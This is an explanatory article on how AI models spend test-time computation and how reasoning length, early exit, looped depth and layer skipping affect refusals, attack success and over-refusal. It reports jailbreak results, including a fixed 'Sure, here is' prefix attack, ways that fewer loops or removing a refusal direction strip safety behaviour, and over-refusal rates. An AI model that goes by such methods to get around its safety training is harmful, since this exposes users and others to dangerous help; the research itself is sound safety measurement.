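# How AI models allocate test-time computation across benign and dangerous requests

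## Test-time computation, refusal and how each is measured

Test-time computation is the computation a trained AI model uses to answer a request, as distinct from the computation used to train it. The amount varies widely. The same chatbot may answer a greeting at once but write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers a math question. Developers also train their models to refuse requests that are dangerous to answer. Researchers who study test-time computation and refusal together ask whether a model uses more computation on requests whose safety is hard to judge, and whether more thinking about a harmful request makes a safe outcome more or less likely.

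### Tokens, layers and reasoning traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. Nearly all current language models are Transformers. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's representation separately. The model's parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer transforms its input. After each forward pass, the model adds one token to the text and starts again. It can therefore use less computation by writing fewer tokens or by stopping partway up the stack (early exit).

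A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of reasoning before its final answer. Special marker tokens separate this reasoning trace from the answer, and researchers measure the trace's length in thinking tokens. Outsiders often cannot see the trace. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, says that the company's programming interface does not show reasoning tokens, although they take up space in the model's context window (the text it can handle at once) and customers pay for them. Anthropic's *extended thinking* page says that for Claude 4 models, the company provides a summary of the trace but bills for its full length. Counting the visible words therefore underestimates the length of the reasoning. Researchers can fully control the trace, including cutting it short or extending it, only with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

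Users and developers can usually ask for more or less thinking, but the effort setting does not fix how much the model thinks. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that no effort level guarantees a thinking block on every request. The model can skip thinking on follow-up requests that only process tool results, even at the highest settings. Two requests at the same setting may therefore get very different numbers of thinking tokens.

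### Counting the computation

Each parameter costs about two arithmetic operations for every token the model processes, one multiplication and one addition, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out. For a whole request, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

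The word "active" matters because mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token. An ordinary model with 8 billion parameters uses all of them, so each token takes about 16 billion operations. A trace of 300 thinking tokens then takes about 4.8 trillion operations, and a trace of 6,000 takes about 96 trillion. Tokens in the prompt and the final answer add to the total at the same rate.

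The approximation leaves out the part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) includes it as an extra 2 × layers × text length × width for each token, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, typical for a model of this size, the 6,000th token takes an extra 1.6 billion operations, a tenth of the basic figure. Over the whole trace, the correction adds about 5%. The number of thinking tokens is therefore a good measure of relative computation within one model, but a poor one for comparing models of different sizes.

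### Four kinds of request

"How does a door lock work?" is a plainly benign request. "My neighbours are on holiday, so how do I break into their house?" is plainly harmful. "How do I open a lock without the key?" is ambiguous, because it could come from a burglar or from somebody who is locked out. It would be a disguised request if the burglar asked for a scene in a novel where one thief teaches another, step by step, to get through a back door. A disguised request can look just like an ambiguous one, because the difference lies in the person asking, whom the model cannot see.

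Judgement difficulty is how hard it is to tell whether an answer would do harm. It is separate from task difficulty, which is how hard it is to produce a good answer. The request about the neighbours' house is easy to judge, even if a useful answer would take a lot of skill. Wording can make a harmless request look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

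*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests models on matched benign, dual-use (open to both good and bad use) and malicious versions of the same task to separate intent from subject matter. Some models that looked safe on average still behaved inconsistently across the versions.

Test sets do not always separate benign requests from dangerous ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. A model that answers such prompts will appear unsafe in the test results.

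### Two error rates

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully, although some papers count any compliance as a success. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of benign prompts that it wrongly refuses. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of 0% but is useless, with an ORR of 100%, and one that answers everything has the opposite scores. If a model refused at random, its two rates would add up to 100%, however often it refused. The further the sum falls below 100%, the better the model tells harmful prompts from benign ones.

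*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measured both rates for four open-weight reasoning models, using 2,500 harmful and 2,885 benign prompts.

| Model (developer) | ASR | ORR | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 86.9% | 6.0% | 92.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think (Allen Institute for AI) | 70.6% | 21.2% | 91.8% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning (Microsoft) | 47.3% | 38.5% | 85.8% |
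| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 26.5% | 44.9% | 71.4% |

The order by ASR is the reverse of the order by ORR. GPT-OSS-20B separates the two kinds of prompt best, but much of its low ASR reflects a general tendency to refuse. All four sums look poor partly because Ri and colleagues chose hard prompts, including many disguised attacks and harmless questions that sound alarming. Error rates depend on the prompts as well as the model, and on easier sets the same Qwen model complied with 11.9% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and refused 1.1% of the safe ones in *XSTest* (2023).

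Whether a prompt gets a harmful answer also depends on the number of tries. If a prompt gets one in 1% of tries, 392 tries have a 98% chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a well-known study had compared its own attack, with 392 responses per prompt, to a rival method with only one.

### How graders tell a refusal from an answer

A person or a program has to label each response. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) recounts that early studies counted an attack as successful if the response did not open with a stock refusal phrase. This phrase matching takes little computation but is often wrong. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared graders with human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Phrase matching was right 70.2% of the time, against 88.2% for Llama-Guard, a model built to classify unsafe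 text. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced a grader that scores how much useful information a response gives, and found that existing automated graders greatly overstated the success of attacks. Most newer graders are language models given written criteria.

Responses that neither refuse nor fully answer are hard to grade with only two labels. *XSTest* counts a response that only suggests alternatives, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, as a full refusal. The instructions to human graders in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) treat responses that sound helpful but withhold the core information in a similar way. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a classifier with separate labels for direct and indirect refusals and counts both towards the ORR. Developers have also begun to train models to give partial answers. OpenAI's method in *From Hard Refusals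 to Safe-Completions* (2025) rewards a model for giving as much help as is safe, which can mean a partial answer without the details that would let somebody act on it.

The choice of grader can affect results more than the differences that researchers want to measure. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 responses to jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's safety training. The graders sorted the responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Depending on the grader, between 1.0% and 24.8% of the responses were labelled as compliance, and between 38.4% and 61.4% as something other than refusals. Even the lowest share of non-refusals was well above the highest share of compliance, so whether a paper counts all non-refusals or only compliance as success matters as much as its grader.

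Small graders caused most of the spread in compliance. They tended to label harmful instructions inside a story as evasion. Without the three smallest, the highest figure was only about twice the lowest. On a second set of 900 responses, one of these small models found no compliance but still agreed with the study's reference grader 78.0% of the time, because most of the responses were plain refusals. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a grader can detect compliance. People do better, but they also disagree. Two human annotators who labelled the same 40 responses from the first set agreed on 85.0% of them.

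Mu ran six published grading methods on 400 responses with human labels. Their F1 scores, which reflect both missed successful attacks and false alarms, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a harder set without outright refusals, only 64.7% of the responses that the JailbreakBench method classified as successful attacks were also labeled successful by humans.

Grader errors are especially awkward for research on thinking. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

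measured ASR = (hit rate × true ASR) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true ASR))

The hit rate is the share of truly harmful answers that the grader catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers. The mix of missed harmful answers and false alarms differs between the models, so their measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite evidence that a grader's errors may vary with response length. An experiment that changes how long a model thinks may also change the length and style of its answers, in which case some of the measured effect could come from the grader.

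Results also depend on which text the grader reads. Ri and colleagues labeled only the final answer, by a vote of four classifiers. Jiang and colleagues graded the trace and the answer separately, and on one set of harmful prompts 22.4% of responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. Counting those responses as failures would make the model appear much more dangerous. *TRACE* (2026) likewise found that an unsafe trace does not always lead to an unsafe answer.

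### Observation and intervention

To describe where a model uses computation, a researcher can send it requests of every kind at one effort setting, without intervening on the model, and check whether the number of thinking tokens rises with judgement difficulty. The same data cannot show what the computation does, because that is a causal question.

Jiang and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence. They found that when reasoning models responded to harmful prompts, unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. Compliance may produce the length, since a refusal can take two sentences while a set of instructions takes a page. An elaborately disguised request could also cause both a long trace and an unsafe answer. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that longer thinking makes models less safe. *SafeRBench* (2025) also found the opposite pattern, with longer responses weakly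 associated with lower risk.

Mathematics has the same problem, without the complication of refusals. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions take more thinking, and that among repeated attempts at the same question, shorter ones are more often correct. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for difficulty, but an attempt may still run long because it went wrong early. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) does not settle whether long responses reflect a question's difficulty or introduce errors.

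Researchers can isolate the effect of thinking length by varying it while keeping the model and prompts the same. Jiang and colleagues did this with R1-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its larger R1. By default, 46.6% of its responses to a set of harmful prompts were safe, compared with 99.7% when the thinking block was empty. The researchers then forced longer thinking by removing the end-of-thinking marker each time the model produced it, until it had done so ten times or written 10,000 thinking tokens. The safe share rose to 61.3%, though it should have fallen if length by itself made responses unsafe.

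Interventions also have weaknesses. This one used only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything once its thinking block was empty would have scored just as well. Editing the trace also puts the model in a situation it may seldom have met in training. Changing an effort setting is less intrusive but controls computation less precisely. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) varied the computation of two fixed models, o1-preview and o1-mini, and acknowledged that attackers could sometimes trick a model into not thinking or into using its computation unproductively. An experiment of this kind needs to report the number of thinking tokens used as well as the setting, and the ORR as well as the ASR.

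## Networks that vary their depth with the input

A standard Transformer runs every token through every layer, whether the token finishes a stock phrase or is the last digit of a calculation. For about ten years, researchers have built networks that can do less work on easy inputs. Some stop partway up the stack, some skip layers in the middle, and looped models repeat one set of layers a variable number of times. Each design needs a rule for when to stop. Researchers chose these rules to save computation without losing accuracy, and have only recently begun to test how the rules affect refusals.

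### Learning when to stop

Alex Graves introduced adaptive computation time in 2016 for recurrent networks, which apply the same parameters repeatedly. At each step, the network updates its internal state and produces a halting value between 0 and 1. It stops once the halting values add up to a threshold just below 1, such as 0.99. The final output is an average of the outputs from all the steps, weighted by their halting values.

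Suppose the halting values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total is 0.1 after one step, 0.4 after two and 1.1 after three, so the network stops at step 3. The weights must add up to 1, so the last step gets the remainder, 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, instead of 0.7. The ponder cost is the number of steps plus the remainder:

ponder cost = 3 + 0.6 = 3.6

Training minimises the network's error plus a constant times the ponder cost. A larger constant penalises computation more heavily. The ponder cost includes the remainder because the number of steps changes only in jumps, while training works by small adjustments. If the first halting value rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the network still takes three steps, but the remainder falls to 0.5 and the ponder cost to 3.5. Enough such adjustments raise the sum of the first two values to 0.99, and the network then stops at step 2.

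PonderNet, which Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell published in 2021, treats each halting value as the probability of stopping at that step if the network has not stopped already. Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) write the overall probability of stopping at step n as

p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n − 1))

where λ(n) is the halting value at step n. The same three values now give probabilities of 0.1, 0.27 and 0.441, which leaves a 0.189 chance of continuing past step 3. Training weights the error at each step by the probability of stopping there. It also penalises the network if these probabilities stray too far from a distribution that the researcher sets in advance.

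The original PonderNet picks its stopping step at random from these probabilities. In this example it would stop after one step in a tenth of runs, even if the answer was poor. Balagansky and Gavrilov instead add up the probabilities and stop once the total passes a threshold. Here the total is 0.1 after one step, 0.37 after two and 0.811 after three, so with a threshold of 0.5 the network always stops after three. On eight language tasks, a small model with random stopping scored 81.2 on average. With the threshold rule and a better halting component, it scored 84.2, about the same as the full network's 84.0.

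### Early exit in Transformers

*Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes translation models that can produce a word after any of six layers. A classifier attached to each layer predicts the next token. Early exit creates a problem for attention, because later tokens look up the states of earlier tokens at every layer, and a token that exited at layer 2 has no state at layer 5. The researchers therefore copied the token's last computed state to the layers above.

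"Depth-Adaptive Transformer" compared several stopping rules. The simplest, a confidence threshold, stops the model once its most likely next token has a high enough probability. Another rule used a small component that estimated after each layer whether to stop. It was trained to choose the layer that best predicted the correct word, after applying a penalty for depth. On a small German–English dataset, a version of this rule roughly matched a six-layer model with an average of 1.42 layers per token. On a much larger English–French dataset, it needed 2.40 layers. The confidence threshold did nearly as well there, with 2.5, but it had to score a vocabulary of 44,000 tokens after every layer, which offset some of the computation saved.

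The exit patterns show which tokens are difficult for such a model. It tended to exit late at the beginning of a sentence and early near the end, and it used few layers for the final full stop and the end-of-text marker. In one sentence, it used extra layers for the French article "les" because the English source had no article to translate. In the two models with the lowest average depth, tokens with a probability above 0.8 mostly came from the first two layers, and tokens below 0.5 mostly came from the fourth layer or later. Under a rule like this, dangerous instructions in predictable wording would get much less computation than a harmless sentence with unusual wording.

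Other researchers varied the signal that tells a network when to stop. DeeBERT, a text classifier from 2020, stops when the entropy of its prediction is low, meaning that most of the probability is on one label. PABEE, from the same year, stops when several layers in a row predict the same label. CALM (2022) applied calibrated confidence thresholds to language models. In mixture-of-depths (2024), a router picks which tokens enter a layer, up to a fixed quota, and the rest skip it. A hard token can therefore get more computation than its neighbours, but a hard prompt gets no more in total than an easy one of the same length.

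Recent work has extended early exit to more of the text and exposed weaknesses in how researchers evaluate it. *ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026) lets individual tokens exit both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes. A token exits once its internal state points in nearly the same direction as the sum of its states at earlier layers. This reduced computation in text generation by up to 25%.

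Li, Shang and Luo (2026) showed in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* that a network can appear adaptive without saving any computation. Their controller scaled each layer's contribution by an amount that varied with the input. Replacing these varying amounts with one fixed amount per layer kept 98.7% of the benefit over using a single average for the whole network. The model still ran every layer and was 30.8% slower than an ordinary one. Evidence for adaptive depth should therefore include a count of the layers that ran.

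*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how much the savings depend on the kind of text. Kaplan attached a small trained component halfway up a 1.5-billion-parameter model and let it produce a token whenever its confidence passed a threshold. He set the threshold for each kind of text so that 90% of the early tokens were among the full model's plausible choices. The model could then produce 96% of tokens early for arithmetic word problems, 57% for customer-service replies, 22% for explanations in English and 8% for the same explanations in Chinese.

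Models that exited early often gave wrong answers even when most of their tokens matched the full model's. Three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each solved all 60 arithmetic test problems at full depth. With early exit at a confidence threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. The model that solved 12 matched its full-depth output on 87% of tokens in arithmetic, a higher rate than on its other tasks. Its responses were about 200 tokens long, and perhaps five of those tokens contained the answer, so errors in those five barely changed the average. Kaplan did not test refusals, but they may have the same problem, since a few tokens near the start of a response can determine whether the model refuses or complies.

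### Looped models

A looped model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before it produces a token. This gives it the depth of a larger network without the extra parameters, and the number of loops can change after training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ouro family of looped models, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of text. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and Ouro-2.6B has 48, and both run their layers up to four times. Each size also has a "Thinking" version with extra training on written reasoning.

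After each loop, a small exit gate estimates a stopping probability. Ouro combines these probabilities with PonderNet's formula and applies Balagansky and Gavrilov's threshold. The researchers found that ordinary training pushed the gate towards always using the maximum number of loops, so they added a term that rewards a spread of depths. They then froze the language model and trained the gate separately, with a target based on how much the latest loop had improved the prediction of the next token:

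target for continuing = σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, so the gate learns to continue. With no improvement, the target is 0.44, which pushes the gate fairly weakly toward stopping.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Ouro-1.4B scored 41% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after three, and a fourth loop added less than a point. With the trained gate, it scored about 66% at an average of 2.5 loops. A simpler rule, which stops when the internal state changes little from one loop to the next, scored within one or two points of the gate. Kaplan tried a similar signal in an ordinary network and found it almost useless for choosing which tokens could exit early. Ouro is trained to make a prediction after every loop, which may explain the difference.

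The rules respond to different signals:

| Method | When computation stops | What the rule responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive computation time, PonderNet | Learned halting values reach a total, or a random draw ends the run | Whether more steps reduced error enough in training to justify their cost |
| Confidence threshold, CALM | One next token is likely enough | Uncertainty about the next token |
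| DeeBERT | Entropy is low | Uncertainty about the label |
| PABEE | Several layers agree | Whether the predicted label has stopped changing |
| ADEPT | The state lines up with earlier states | Whether the internal state has settled |
| Mixture-of-depths | The token misses a layer's quota | The token's priority over others |
| Ouro's exit gate | Total stopping probability passes a threshold | Expected improvement in predicting the next token |

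None of these signals measures whether a request is harmful. A learned rule could still come to use more computation on harmful requests if extra depth improved prediction on them.

### Do harmful requests get more loops?

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, compared how many loops Ouro models run on harmful and harmless prompts. At the setting that stopped earliest, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.439 loops on harmful prompts and 2.397 on harmless ones. The difference never exceeded 0.058 of a loop for any model or threshold. The gate clearly doesn't treat harmful requests specially, but it could still respond to how hard a prompt is to judge, since harmful prompts aren't necessarily harder to judge than harmless ones.

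The researchers also asked how much a better rule could achieve. They measured the refusal gap, the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. For each prompt, they looked at Ouro-1.4B's results and picked the smallest number of loops that gave the right behaviour, within a budget for the average number of loops. This hindsight rule reached a gap of 90 points with an average of 1.52 loops, better than the full model at four loops. Some of that gain may be luck, since the rule picks a good result from several attempts at each prompt.

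A more realistic rule used one depth for all harmful prompts and another for all harmless ones. Its gap was between 6 points worse and 11 points better than that of a single fixed depth for every prompt. Changing the number of loops would therefore have helped little even with a perfect detector of harmful requests, because the useful information was which individual prompts needed more depth.

### Refusal at different numbers of loops

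Evidence on whether depth makes a model safer is thin. It comes mainly from four papers, three of them from October 2026, and all the models tested are open-weight with at most 8 billion parameters.

Zhu and colleagues ran the first of these tests when they released Ouro. They gave the models 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI dataset, with one to eight loops, and had GPT-4o score each response for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Responses became safer as the number of loops increased, even beyond the four used in training. At four loops, three responses from Ouro-1.4B-Thinking (0.9%) and one from Ouro-2.6B-Thinking (0.3%) got the worst score.

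In Ouro-1.4B, the internal states for 100 harmful and 100 benign questions, all beginning with "How to", moved further apart with more loops. Most of the questions that got unsafe answers lay near the boundary between the two groups, which suggests the model fails most often on requests it has trouble identifying as harmful or benign. This is the closest the work on depth comes to connecting computation with how hard a request is to judge, but it is a correlation in one small model.

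The HEx-PHI result is also weaker than it looks. The dataset contains only harmful requests, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal. The models also get worse at other tasks beyond four loops. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 76% at four loops to 39% at eight, and a model that is less able to answer questions will give less help with harmful requests too.

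Azizi and colleagues used 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, and measured mathematical ability at the same depths with 120 school problems. Shallow models often produce garbled text, which a grader can mistake for compliance, so the researchers removed repetitive responses before calculating the safety figures.

| Model | Measure | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
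| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | ASR | 62.2% | 20.5% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| | ORR | 17.3% | 6.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| | Mathematics solved | 30.8% | 69.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | ASR | 34.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| | ORR | 13.3% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics solved | 51.7% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 80.0% |

The smaller model at two loops is the most worrying case. A company that halved the computation in this way would keep 89% of the model's mathematical ability, but the attack success rate (ASR) would be more than five times as high. Nearly all responses at that depth were coherent. The larger model lost very little at two loops, and its ASR rose sharply only at one loop.

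The one-loop figures for the smaller model are less reliable, because only 98 of its 260 responses to harmful prompts passed the text filter. Azizi and colleagues therefore also used a test that generates no text, comparing the probabilities the model gives to a compliant opening sentence and to a refusal. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking gave compliance the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops and on 77.0% at one, while the figure for harmless prompts hardly changed. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect on this test. Refusal also declined faster than mathematical ability in all three models with complete results, but the difference was statistically clear only for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

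The shallow models could still recognise harmful requests. A simple classifier that reads Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's internal state could rank a harmful prompt above a harmless one 96.7% of the time after one loop, against 98.6% after four. However, the direction in the internal state associated with refusing was still quite different after one loop from the one at full depth. Removing that direction from Ouro-1.4B at four loops cut its refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 13%. The later loops seem to matter less for detecting harm than for turning the detection into a refusal.

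Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found a less tidy pattern. They tested the ordinary versions of Ouro on four sets of harmful prompts. They then attacked the models with three automated methods for writing jailbreak prompts. These are the resulting attack success rates:

| Model | Prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
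| | Jailbreak | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| | Jailbreak | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

On plain prompts, four loops were somewhat safer than one, but safety rose and fell in between. Under attack, both models were much less safe at four loops than at one. A deeper model may be better both at refusing open requests and at following disguised ones. It may also score as less safe because it writes better answers. The study's grader did not count vague or very short responses as harmful, and a model with one loop may fail to produce anything substantial.

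Azizi and colleagues got the opposite result with simpler jailbreaks, which add a fixed instruction such as telling the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here is". With the most effective of these jailbreaks, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's ASR was 71.7% at full depth and 83.0% at one loop. The two studies used different attacks, graders and versions of the model, so it isn't clear which difference explains the opposite results. In both studies, the safety score at one depth was a poor guide to the score at another.

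Standard safety training can make a model's behaviour differ even more between depths. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-1.4B on examples of safe behaviour, applying the training only to the output of the fourth loop. At four loops, the new model complied with 31.9% of plain harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the safe prompts in *XSTest*. At two loops, it complied with 9.0% of the harmful prompts and refused 62.8% of the safe ones.

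Azizi and colleagues had some success fine-tuning Ouro-1.4B on refusals with a random number of loops for each example. At one loop, the model refused 98.4% of harmful prompts and 58.5% of harmless ones, while a version trained only at the last loop refused about as many harmful prompts but 86.5% of harmless ones. A 58.5% refusal rate on harmless prompts is still too high for practical use, but the model kept its full accuracy in mathematics at four loops. The method worked better on Huginn, a looped model from 2025 trained with an average of 32 loops. Training at the last loop left an attack success rate of 19.4% at four loops, while training at random depths kept the rate at or below 4.0% at every depth from 1 to 32.

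### Skipping layers

There is even less evidence on layer skipping in ordinary Transformers. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested two existing methods, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, which add trained routers to Llama-3-8B-Instruct so that tokens can bypass some of its computation. On harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, the original model gave harmful responses 8.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% with FlexiDepth and 31.3% with DiffSkip.

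Li and Harris then restored skipped layers one at a time, which made responses safer for some layers and more harmful for others. Restoring computation while the model read the prompt helped more consistently than restoring it while the model wrote its answer.

Azizi and colleagues removed layers from an ordinary model, Qwen3-1.7B, and saw a different pattern. With two of its 28 layers removed, the model kept 63% of its mathematical ability and 89% of its refusal gap. With half removed, it solved almost no problems and gave little harmful help, because it could hardly answer at all. The difference may arise because FlexiDepth and DiffSkip train their added components to preserve output quality, which keeps the model able to answer, but nothing in that training protects its refusals.

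Li and Harris used their findings to train their own router, SafeDepth. They took requests that had received unsafe answers, changed which layers ran, and generated new answers. They trained the router on the changes that made an answer safe, and used benign requests to guard against new refusals. On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth gave harmful responses 30.2% of the time and used 24.5% less computation than FlexiDepth.

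Counting over-refusal narrows the full model's lead. Full-depth Llama wrongly refused 21.9% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts, against 5.5% for FlexiDepth and 8.6% for SafeDepth. The two error rates add up to 30.2% for the full model, 47.1% for FlexiDepth and 38.8% for SafeDepth. By this measure, choosing the layers with safety in mind closed about half the gap between FlexiDepth and the full model.

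## Reasoning length and the difficulty of the task

In a model with a fixed depth, the computation used on a request depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes. A reasoning model stops thinking when it produces the marker that ends its trace, which it picks the same way it picks any other token. No built-in rule gives harder problems more tokens, so any relation between length and difficulty has to come from training.

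### How training sets the length

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one widely copied training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, wrote 16 attempts at each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The reward ignored how long the reasoning was and what it contained. DeepSeek then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

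advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose all 16 attempts use the markers properly and four are correct. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.58. If the correct attempts are mostly the ones in which the model checked its work, training makes checking more common and the traces longer.

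R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. After step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens. Both length and accuracy jumped, which suggests the old limit had been cutting off useful reasoning.

The same formula explains why models can waste tokens on easy questions. If all 16 attempts are correct, they all get the same reward and every advantage is zero. Training then favors neither a 40-token trace nor a 900-token one, and habits the model picked up on hard problems can carry over. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Performative Thinking?* that training on final answers alone gives little reason to expect trace length to match difficulty.

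Developers can also reward length directly. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with a small model that answers questions about images. The model's responses became much longer, but its accuracy hardly changed.

A length penalty works in the opposite direction by subtracting a small amount from the reward for each token. With a penalty of 0.00001 per token, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens earns 0.98 and a correct answer after 20,000 earns 0.80. Attempts at an easy question no longer all earn the same reward, so training favours the shorter ones. Too large a penalty teaches the model to guess. At 0.0001 per token, the correct 20,000-token answer would earn −1, while a wrong guess after 500 tokens would earn −0.05.

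### Controlling length from outside

Effort settings influence how long a trained model reasons. According to Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* guide, the company inserts the effort level into the model's prompt, so the setting works more like an instruction than a limit. Anthropic's *Effort* page lists up to five levels for each Claude model, from low to max. Most models default to high, while Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. The same level produces different amounts of thinking on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

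The main developers now also let the model adjust its thinking within each level. With what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking, Claude almost always thinks before answering at high effort, but may skip thinking on simple requests at medium or low effort. OpenAI says that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level, with totals from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google's *Gemini thinking* page describes the same behaviour as dynamic thinking, the default for Gemini models. The developers' pages describe what the models are meant to do and give no measurements of how well reasoning length matches difficulty.

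It has become harder to turn thinking off. Anthropic keeps adaptive thinking on at all times in Claude Fable 5.2, and Opus 5.5 returns an error if a developer tries to disable it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models reject an effort setting of "none". Users can still prompt Claude to think less. Anthropic suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message.

Token budgets limit the length of the reasoning trace. Google Cloud offers one for Gemini 2.5 and earlier models, which by default think for up to 8,192 tokens. Gemini 3 models use thinking levels instead, and Anthropic has replaced budgets with effort on its newer models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all still let developers cap the total output, including the answer. Google warns that this cap doesn't change how much thinking the model attempts, so a model that reaches it partway through its reasoning may return nothing. In a safety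 test, a grader could mistake that empty response for a refusal. OpenAI recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and the answer when they first try a model.

Budget forcing overrides the model's choice of how long to reason. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 with a small reasoning model called s1. To shorten a reasoning trace, the researcher inserts the end-of-thinking marker and lets the model answer. To extend it, the researcher waits until the model produces the marker, then replaces it with a word such as "Wait". Jiang and colleagues used a version of this method on R1-8B.

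### Overthinking on easy problems

In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, to add 2 and 3. The model reached the answer in 39 tokens. In what the researchers call overthinking, it then solved the problem twelve more times, using methods that included binary and Roman numerals, and finished after 901 tokens.

The same pattern held on three sets of mathematics problems. When QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 reached a correct answer, its first solution was correct more than 92% of the time. That first solution generally took up less than 60% of the response. The models also produced more solutions to easier problems. On the two easiest levels of MATH500, a set of competition problems, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions, compared with 3.0 on the two hardest. Total tokens still rose with each level because solutions to harder problems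 were longer.

| Average tokens per response | Elementary school problems (ASDiv) | Harder grade-school problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, not a reasoning model | 166 | 220 | 553 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 742 | 773 | 2,408 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 845 | 1,056 | 2,704 |

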